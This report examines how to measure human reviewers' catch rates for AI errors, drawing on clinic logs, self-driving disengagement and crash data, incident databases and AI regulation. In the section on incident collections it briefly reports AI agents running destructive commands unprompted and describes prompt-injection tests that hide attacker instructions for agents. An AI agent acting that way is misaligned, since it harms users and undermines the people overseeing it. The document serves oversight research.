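| 4. No estimate | None of these, or a range too wide to answer the question |

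Tier 3 is especially weak here because reviewers have no direct knowledge of what they missed. A factor of 100 is too lenient for catch rates. A better rule would be to give no answer if the range is consistent with both a yes and a no.

Tier 2 estimates can rest heavily on a single source. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that American conversations in which someone sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of bad responses rose by two-thirds while their share fell from 60% to about a third, which is a good argument for having a denominator. However, the shares rest on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, and if competitors' products improved more slowly, the fall was smaller.

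### The minimum record

A catch-rate claim needs seven entries. Software could log some of them automatically, but the others require somebody to judge whether an output was right.

| Entry | Why the claim needs it |
|---|---|
| Outputs produced | Shows how much of the AI's work no reviewer saw |
| Outputs reviewed | Allows the office to scale up the results of a re-review sample |
| Errors caught | Gives the numerator |
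| Re-review sample | Reveals misses that nobody has noticed |
| False alarms, with the text before and after | Separates catches from needless changes and shows which changes did damage |
| Severity of each error | Stops many trivial catches from hiding a few serious misses |
| Who found each error, and when | Credits the right review step and identifies the version of the AI |

Suppose a clinic's AI drafts 20,000 replies in a quarter, none with more than one error. Clinicians discard 8,000 unread and write their own. They read the other 12,000, editing 1,500 and sending 10,500 unchanged. An expert then checks random samples of 300 edited replies and 700 unchanged ones, comparing each with the original draft.

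Among the 300 edited replies, the expert finds that 120 edits fixed an error, 30 turned a correct draft into a wrong reply, and 150 changed only the wording. Among the 700 unchanged replies, 28 contain an error. Scaled up to the whole quarter, these counts become 600 catches, 150 harmful edits, 750 wording-only edits and 420 misses. The catch rate is 600 out of 1,020 errors, or 59%.

A clinic that logged only that an edit was made would probably count all 1,500 edits as catches, giving a catch rate of 78%. It would also overlook the 150 errors that clinicians introduced. The drafts that clinicians read contained 1,020 errors, and the replies they sent contained 570, made up of the 420 they missed and the 150 they introduced. Review therefore removed a net 450 errors, a quarter fewer than the 600 that clinicians caught.

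Some catches also make no difference to the patient, because a later check would have stopped the error anyway. If 200 of the 600 catches were wrong doses, and a pharmacist who checks every prescription would have stopped 90% of them, then 180 of the errors would never have reached a patient even without the clinicians' review. The clinicians' catch rate is still 59%, but their review kept only 420 errors from patients.

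The pharmacist's record on errors that the clinicians missed is a poor guide to what she would have caught without them, because those errors may be harder than average to spot. The clinic could send a random sample of drafts straight to her, with an expert checking them before anything reached a patient. This would also measure the AI's base rate of errors, since nobody would have corrected those drafts beforehand.

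Severity can reverse the conclusion about whether review works. If reviewers catch 450 of 500 trivial errors and 20 of 100 serious ones, their overall catch rate is 78%, but they miss 80% of the serious errors. Timing matters because an error that a clinician notices an hour after sending the reply is a miss at the review step, even if she then corrects it. The vendor may also update the AI halfway through the quarter, in which case a single catch rate would combine results from two different versions.

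Santoro wants medical denominators broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, since an average can hide worse results for some patients. An average could also hide weaker review for some patients, for instance if clinicians miss more errors in replies to those who write in a second language. But such breakdowns need much larger samples. If the clinic split its 700 rechecked replies evenly among ten groups, the expert would find about three errors in each.

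### Why takeovers per mile are not a catch rate

Tests of self-driving cars provide something close to a public record of people overruling an AI. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) expects test drivers to monitor the road, supervise the system and take over immediately if necessary. Since 2014, companies have had to report each year how often these drivers took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) reports over 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025. Anyone can calculate a company's rate of takeovers, known as disengagements, per mile.

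Two invented test fleets show why the result says little about the drivers.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Test miles | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Driving errors by the AI | 50 | 200 |
| Errors the driver stopped by taking over | 40 | 20 |
| Errors the driver let pass | 10 | 180 |
| Takeovers when nothing was wrong | 10 | 30 |
| Disengagements per 1,000 miles | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% |

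The public would see only the miles and 50 disengagements for each fleet. Miles measure exposure, but calculating a catch rate requires the number of errors the AI made. Disengagements include false alarms as well as catches. A driver who stops paying attention takes over less often, so worse supervision improves the company's record. Crashes reveal some of the errors that drivers fail to correct, but probably few of them, because a car that drifts out of its lane on an empty road usually doesn't crash.

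California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says it didn't design its disengagement reports for comparing companies. Companies never had to file them for cars operating under deployment permits, which are required for commercial service. The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it dropped disengagement reports because they included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. A test driver's takeover now has to be reported only if a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. Commenters had asked for this change, partly to reduce the burden of reporting.

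California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says the new rules also require data on miles travelled, hard braking and immobilised vehicles, and more reporting of collisions. This is probably an improvement for road safety, since hard braking is a more objective measure than a driver's decision to take over. But the change is a loss for the study of human oversight, because the precautionary takeovers included the false alarms and may have included some catches. For example, a takeover that prevents a collision may no longer be reportable if the software works as designed but misjudges a cyclist.

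The companies could calculate a catch rate themselves if they kept their sensor recordings. For each takeover, they could simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened, which would separate catches from false alarms. They could also search a random sample of uninterrupted driving for errors that the driver let pass.

### Crash reports without miles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has collected reports of crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies named in the order to report a crash if a self-driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash caused certain kinds of injury or damage. The order doesn't require companies to report their mileage or fleet size, and NHTSA warns that it has not adjusted the crash counts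 for either. This is at odds with Santoro's statement that miles driven are as accessible as crashes.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore had to estimate the miles. For 2024, they interpolated an industry association's figures to get about 57 million miles. For 2025, they scaled up mileage milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, to cover the whole industry, and got about 187 million. NHTSA's data included 537 reported crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, so the estimated rates were 9.4 and 5.4 crashes per million miles.

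To scale up, they averaged two figures for Waymo's share of the industry, 49% of the miles and 68% of the crash reports. Using the second figure assumes that Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as other companies' cars, which is something a crash rate should test. Using 49% alone gives a 2025 total of about 234 million miles and a rate of 4.4 crashes per million miles, while using 68% alone gives about 137 million miles and a rate of 7.5. The rate fell in both cases, but by anywhere from 20% to 54%.

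In June 2025, NHTSA also set a minimum level of property damage for reporting less severe crashes and stopped asking several companies to report the same crash. Both rule changes reduce the 2025 count, so the crash rate may have fallen even less.

Even perfectly accurate crash rates would reveal little about human supervision. The crash rate of driverless cars measures the AI alone. Comparing it with the rate for cars that have safety drivers might show whether the drivers help, but companies presumably remove drivers first where the software performs best, which would bias the comparison.

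Supervising a driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, is more like ordinary review of AI output. NHTSA requires reports of these systems' more serious crashes too, and in some of them the driver failed to catch the system's error. The order doesn't cover cases where a driver corrected the system in time. Some crashes also go unreported, because many of these cars can't transmit much data and the manufacturer may never learn what happened.

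The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, has asked NHTSA to require standardised reporting of miles travelled. Auto Innovators, the carmakers' trade group, objects that the crash data lack context because nobody has adjusted them for the number of vehicles or miles travelled. That criticism is fair, but the group's members could supply some of the missing data, since they know how many cars they have sold.

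### What current law requires

Santoro, writing in April 2026, expected the EU's duty to report AI incidents to take effect that August, and formally it did. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, meaning those that lead directly or indirectly to certain kinds of harm. Providers must report as soon as they establish that the AI caused the incident, or probably did, with an outer limit of 15 days.

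The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, has since removed most of Article 73's immediate effect. It doesn't change Article 73's date but postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies therefore appear to have almost nothing to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

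*The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum around the time of the amendment, notes that the final guidance on Article 73 was still missing. The European Commission had published only a draft and a reporting template.

Once the duty takes full effect, it will supply the numerator for a rate of serious harm. Reports will not cover the errors that reviewers catch in time, because those normally lead to no harm. The duty also does not require a company to say how many outputs its system produced. Even with perfect compliance, the authorities would have a list of serious misses and other failures but could not calculate a catch rate from it.

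The act's rules on post-market monitoring are more promising. They require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform in use but, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, don't specify a method. The amendment gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on monitoring plans, including a template. If the template included outputs reviewed, errors caught, false alarms and the results of a re-review sample, European regulators could have catch rates for some systems within a few years. Otherwise, companies can choose measures that leave out human review.

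The American state laws are narrower. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's SB 53 covers a handful of developers of the most advanced models. The developers must report catastrophic harm, security breaches and losses of control, but the law doesn't require the reports to be made public. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Neither law would normally cover a fabricated citation or a wrong dose in one patient's notes.

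| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, incident reports for high-risk systems | Applies formally, with little effect before December 2027 | Serious harm | None |
| EU AI Act, post-market monitoring of high-risk systems | As above, with guidance due by September 2027 | Depends on the company's plan | Depends on the company's plan |
| EU AI Act, incident reports for the most powerful general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025 | Serious incidents | None |
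| California's SB 53 | In force | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, losses of control | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | None |
| NHTSA's crash order | In force | Crashes | None |
| California's self-driving rules | Adopted, with some provisions still being phased in | System failures, hard braking, immobilised vehicles, collisions | Miles |

None of the rules in the table requires a count of the AI errors that reached a human reviewer. Only California's self-driving rules clearly require a measure of exposure.

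### Who holds the missing logs

Model developers can count the outputs they serve. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that more than 80% of deployments depend on three developers, so a few companies could supply much of the data on usage. But developers usually can't tell whether a doctor later corrected a draft. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their computers, the developer may see nothing. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore argues that reporting duties should extend along the whole supply chain.

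The company that sells the finished product, such as an AI scribe, is often better placed to supply these data. If clinicians edit inside its software, it can store both the draft and the final text, but it can't tell from the text alone which edits were catches or which unchanged drafts were wrong. Only the hospital, law firm or agency that uses the product can readily combine the edits with patient files, case records and later complaints, and have an expert check a sample of what its reviewers passed.

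Insurers also have records of errors that lead to claims. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers build a shared incident database and work with model developers to track how much their customers use AI. Insurers could then calculate claims per unit of use, which they need to set prices. Several of the contributors work in insurance and would benefit from a market for AI insurance, but the data would also be useful to others. Insurers might help most with measuring catch rates by offering lower premiums to customers who recheck a random sample of approved outputs.

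An organisation that could produce the missing numbers may prefer not to. A clinic that rechecks 700 replies and finds 28 errors would have up to 28 patients to contact, and its record of the errors could be used against it in court. Matias and Zhang call for systems that make reporting less burdensome, and Trout and colleagues suggest a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. To provide data on catch rates, any such scheme would have to accept the results of routine rechecks, including the number of outputs checked, as well as reports of individual incidents.

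## What can a collection of catches show when no denominator exists?

Individual cases are still nearly all the evidence we have about much of human review. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a 2026 review of 11 studies of software that advises doctors, found none that reported how often clinicians agreed with the software or overrode it. Cases are worth studying even before anyone measures a rate, and they can show some things that a rate can't.

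### What a single case can establish

One documented catch can show that reviewers are able to catch a particular kind of error. If a vendor claims that no reader could notice when an AI scribe leaves out a symptom, a single case of a nurse noticing is enough to refute it. One miss likewise refutes the claim that review stops every error. Neither argument needs a denominator, because a single counterexample disproves a claim about all cases.

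Surprising cases teach more than expected ones. *The clinical case report* explains that case reports can't produce rates or prove causes, but a cluster of them can signal an epidemic or a side effect of a new drug. Thalidomide came under suspicion this way because the malformations were otherwise so rare that even a few needed an explanation. It isn't surprising when a lawyer catches a fabricated citation, so the fiftieth example adds very little. We would learn much more from a case in which a lawyer noticed a missing precedent without redoing the research.

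A detailed account can also show what made the reviewer suspect an error, what information they had and what they had the authority to do. In 2025, gun-detection software at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, mistook a student's bag of Doritos for a gun. According to the school system's timeline in The Banner, the software sent an alert at 7:04 p.m., and within two minutes safety staff had looked at the image and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal still reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Armed police came and handcuffed the student.

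The reviewers could see the mistake from the picture alone, but they had less authority than it appeared. East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun* explains that no further police or safety action is supposed to follow a cancellation, and that other staff receive alerts and cancellations only for awareness. Yet nothing prevented a principal who had seen the alert from acting on it. Anyone designing a review step can learn from this one case, but not from a precise catch rate for the reviewers, to ask whether a cancellation reaches and binds everyone who saw the alert.

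Such details are easy to lose when coding many cases at once. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) codes 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, and for this one it lists the lack of a human confirmation step before the armed response as a contributing failure. This may mean that nobody checked with the reviewers before calling the police. But a reader would probably conclude that the school had no human review, when three officials had reviewed the alert and judged it correctly. The AI Incident Database stores a CNN report that mentions the cancellation.

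A single case can contain a comparison. In *Lacey*, Judge Wilner looked up some of the authorities and caught two errors that two law firms had missed, apparently because nobody there had looked anything up. He had found the brief persuasive, so reading it attentively would not have been enough. The case suggests that reviewers should look up citations rather than judge whether they sound right, and a planted-error test could measure how much that helps.

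### Cases as a source of tests

Cases can also show which errors a test leaves out. *The Agent Incident Registry* compares its 487 records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents. In every InjecAgent test, an attacker has hidden an instruction in material that the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, including cases in which agents ran destructive commands on their own. We can see that InjecAgent doesn't test for these failures without knowing how common they are.

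Testers could choose planted errors for human reviewers in the same way, but they shouldn't take them only from a collection of catches. Such a collection contains only errors that somebody noticed, so the test would probably be too easy. Errors that reviewers are known to have missed are better models for the planted ones.

The registry can't show whether requiring a person to approve an AI agent's actions helps prevent harm. Among its records of generative AI agents that took some action, 8% of those with required approval involved real harm, compared with 54% of those with fully autonomous agents. But 23 of the 25 records with approval are research demonstrations or reports of security flaws, which hardly ever involve real harm, compared with 26 of the 59 fully autonomous ones. When the registry's team gave both groups the same mix of sources, in a check on the full catalogue, the shares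 involving real harm became 41% and 45%. Even this check depends on only three approval records from outside research and flaw reports.

### Comparing incidents that did and did not draw a response

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 4,743 reports about them. They accept that this sample is biased and not representative of AI harms, so they compared incidents within the database.

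Since 2023, the database's editors had been tagging reports as "responses" if they were official acknowledgements from whoever built or used the AI. Forty-eight incidents had at least one response, and Richards and colleagues asked how these differed from similar incidents without one.

Responses were less common in the database when it was clear who was responsible, contrary to what one might expect. The same organisation had developed and deployed the AI in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with a response. Richards and colleagues then read the responses and found that only 5 of the 163 met the editors' definition. Many of the others recorded what victims, schools or legislators had said.

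The reading is the more convincing part of the study because it shows what particular organisations did. Microsoft, for instance, answered the failure of its chatbot Tay with a blog post but opened an inquiry when its AI harmed another organisation. These facts hold regardless of how incidents were selected for the database, and they suggest a hypothesis about whom companies take seriously.

The percentages are weaker evidence. With 48 incidents, the 95% interval around 33% runs from 22% to 47%, so the difference from 45% could be chance. Deepfakes were also becoming common just as the editors started tagging, so these incidents may have had a better chance of receiving a tag. Comparing groups within a catalogue removes the bias only if selection affects both groups alike, as with the comparison of two offices. Richards and colleagues say they avoid claims about all incidents, yet in their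 discussion they state without qualification that a known responsible party doesn't make a response more likely, which their data could support only for incidents in the database.

A researcher could study human review this way by pairing each caught error with a similar one a reviewer missed, then comparing the time, information and authority each reviewer had. Ten pairs might suggest that reviewers who can see the source document do better, but they couldn't show how much better. They also couldn't show that the document was the reason, because an office that supplies source documents may also give its reviewers more time.

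### A study that reports shares

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) asks how often anything stops a harmful AI system. Two language models from rival companies independently coded 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and Perez resolved their disagreements under written rules. Perez then excluded incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these (80%), nothing stopped the system before the harm was complete.

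Most of Perez's wording describes only the sample. In the results section, Perez calls non-interruption the prevailing pattern "in this corpus". Perez also acknowledges that a database of things that went wrong will contain few stops, and that a stop which quietly prevents harm is less likely to be reported. But in the conclusion to the same part of the article, Perez also claims that "Harmful systems are seldom stopped", which goes beyond the sample. If an event that somebody stopped is only a quarter as likely to enter the database as one that nobody stopped, then people stopped about half of all such events. If it is a twentieth as likely, they stopped 83%.

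A correct version of that sentence would be:

Of 1,213 incidents in the AI Incident Database in which AI was central to the harm, 972 had no stop recorded in the published reports.

This names the catalogue, gives the count and makes clear that the coders knew only what someone had published.

Perez argues that this selection does not invalidate the findings about how harmful systems are stopped. Of the 241 stops, 209 came from institutions such as companies, regulators and courts, and only 32 from a technical cut-off inside the system. But a cut-off that works instantly will often prevent the harm, which leaves nothing to report, while a court order usually comes after the harm is well documented. The 32 recorded cases could therefore be a tiny fraction of all technical stops. Perez may be right that institutions matter more than technical cut-offs, but the database could show the same pattern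 if the opposite were true.

### How to scope a collection

Suppose a clinic wants to publish cases of errors in AI-drafted letters to patients (the numbers are invented). If it asks staff for good examples, it might get 30 catches and no misses. It would do better to write down four things before anyone starts looking:

- **Population:** AI-drafted letters that clinicians at its three sites reviewed before sending.
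- **Period:** January to June 2026.
- **Search method:** read every entry in the correction log, the complaints file and the pharmacists' queries.
- **Inclusion rule:** any factual error about treatment for which the clinic still has both the AI's draft and the letter it sent.

When the population and period are stated, readers know which staff and which version of the AI the cases concern, and the clinic can't add a spectacular catch from somewhere else.

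A written search method lets other people repeat the search and look for gaps in it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) started with 3,754 records in two incident databases and retrieved 979 through three search routes. Removing 29 duplicates and 255 records that met an exclusion rule left 695. A later check of a sample found 23 incidents that the search had missed, or 8.2% of the sample. If that sample was drawn at random from the records the search had passed over, the search missed about 230 incidents in total.

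Reporting what each rule removed also shows readers whom the results leave out. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, studied whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of AI risk that later led to incidents. Of the 9,001 incidents they began with, 6,771 involved no company registered with the US securities regulator and 329 lacked the necessary filings, which left 1,901. They found that for half of these, companies had never disclosed the relevant type of risk. Readers can see that this result doesn't cover private companies such as OpenAI.

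An inclusion rule keeps collectors from dropping awkward cases only if they include every case that meets it. For the clinic, this means including dozens of corrected dates along with the one dramatic overdose. Suppose the clinic's log contains 64 catches, and the clinic then searches for misses at the same sites, over the same months and for as many hours, and finds 25.

The collection now has 64 catches among 89 known errors, or 72%. If clinicians logged every catch, the catch rate can't be higher than that, but it could be much lower. If another 200 errors went out unnoticed, for example, the rate is only 22%. Even an equally hard search can't supply the errors that nobody found. To find those, the clinic would have to recheck letters it had already approved, which is part of the minimum record for a rate.

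Other kinds of rigour have the same limit. Perez registered the coding rules before resolving the disagreements, which made it harder to favour convenient answers but couldn't change which incidents had reached the database. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that 19 of 36 public AI failures were "silent", meaning that no monitoring alert went off. The paper calls the finding robust partly because adding 14 synthetic incidents barely changed the share, from 53% to 52%. But synthetic incidents can't reveal what is missing from the public record. The true share is probably higher, since some silent failures have never been found.

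### Six claims and the evidence they need

Authors can still describe a well-scoped collection accurately. For example, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) calls its incidents a sample of publicly visible failures, not a complete census. The last column of this table gives similarly limited wording for a collection of catches, with *Lacey* and the invented clinic as examples.

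| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a collection alone allows |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers have caught this kind of error | One well-documented case | "In April 2025, a judge caught two faulty citations in an AI-assisted brief." |
| Looking up sources helps reviewers catch errors | A test that compares reviewers who do and don't look them up, with the same errors | "The judge had looked up authorities, and apparently the lawyers had not. This is worth testing." |
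| Reviewers catch most errors of this kind | Catches, plus misses estimated from a re-review sample | "We found 64 catches and 25 misses. We do not know how many errors nobody found." |
| Site A's reviewers catch more than Site B's | Catch rates for similar errors at both sites, or good reason to think that selection works the same way at both | "Site A recorded more catches, which may reflect better logging or more errors." |
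| Review leaves fewer errors than the AI alone | Catches and the errors that reviewers introduced, from the same outputs | "Reviewers corrected these 64 errors. We did not count correct drafts that they made worse." |
| Review makes this system safe | The number and severity of errors that still get through, the harm they do, and a stated limit on acceptable harm | "Review stopped some serious errors. We do not know how many reached patients." |

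### When readers infer a rate anyway

People who compile case collections may reply that they never meant to state a rate, and often this is fair. A training manual with 20 errors that radiologists caught is meant to teach people what errors look like, and few readers will take it as evidence of how many the radiologists missed.

Readers are more likely to infer a rate from a collection if it contains only successes and someone uses it to answer whether review works. *Case reports describing treatments in the emergency medicine literature* discusses a 2003 report about a patient whose persistent hiccups stopped after the Heimlich manoeuvre. The paper argues that the doctors should have said how many other patients had received the treatment, because reporting only successes may imply a success rate of 100%.

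Warning readers about the bias may not stop it from influencing them. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, then asked them to bet on a new company. Participants acknowledged that the examples were biased, but the examples still influenced their bets. Betting on a company is different from judging a review process, but a reader who knows little else about AI oversight may well react similarly.

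Authors can also draw conclusions that overlook their own warnings. Jiao and colleagues define prevalence as frequency within their collection of reports, and repeatedly caution that some harms rarely get reported. Yet they conclude that child-related AI harm is "overwhelmingly sociotechnical", meaning that it comes mainly from how people deploy and use AI rather than from the model itself. People who quote that conclusion will probably leave out the definition.

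Stating the limit on what a number shows in the same sentence as the number helps, as does printing known misses next to the catches. *The value of case reports* similarly encourages doctors to publish negative outcomes as well as positive ones. If a company sends a regulator 40 catches to show that its reviewers are effective, it is relying on a rate even if it never states one. The regulator should ask how many errors the company looked for among the outputs its reviewers approved, and how many it found.
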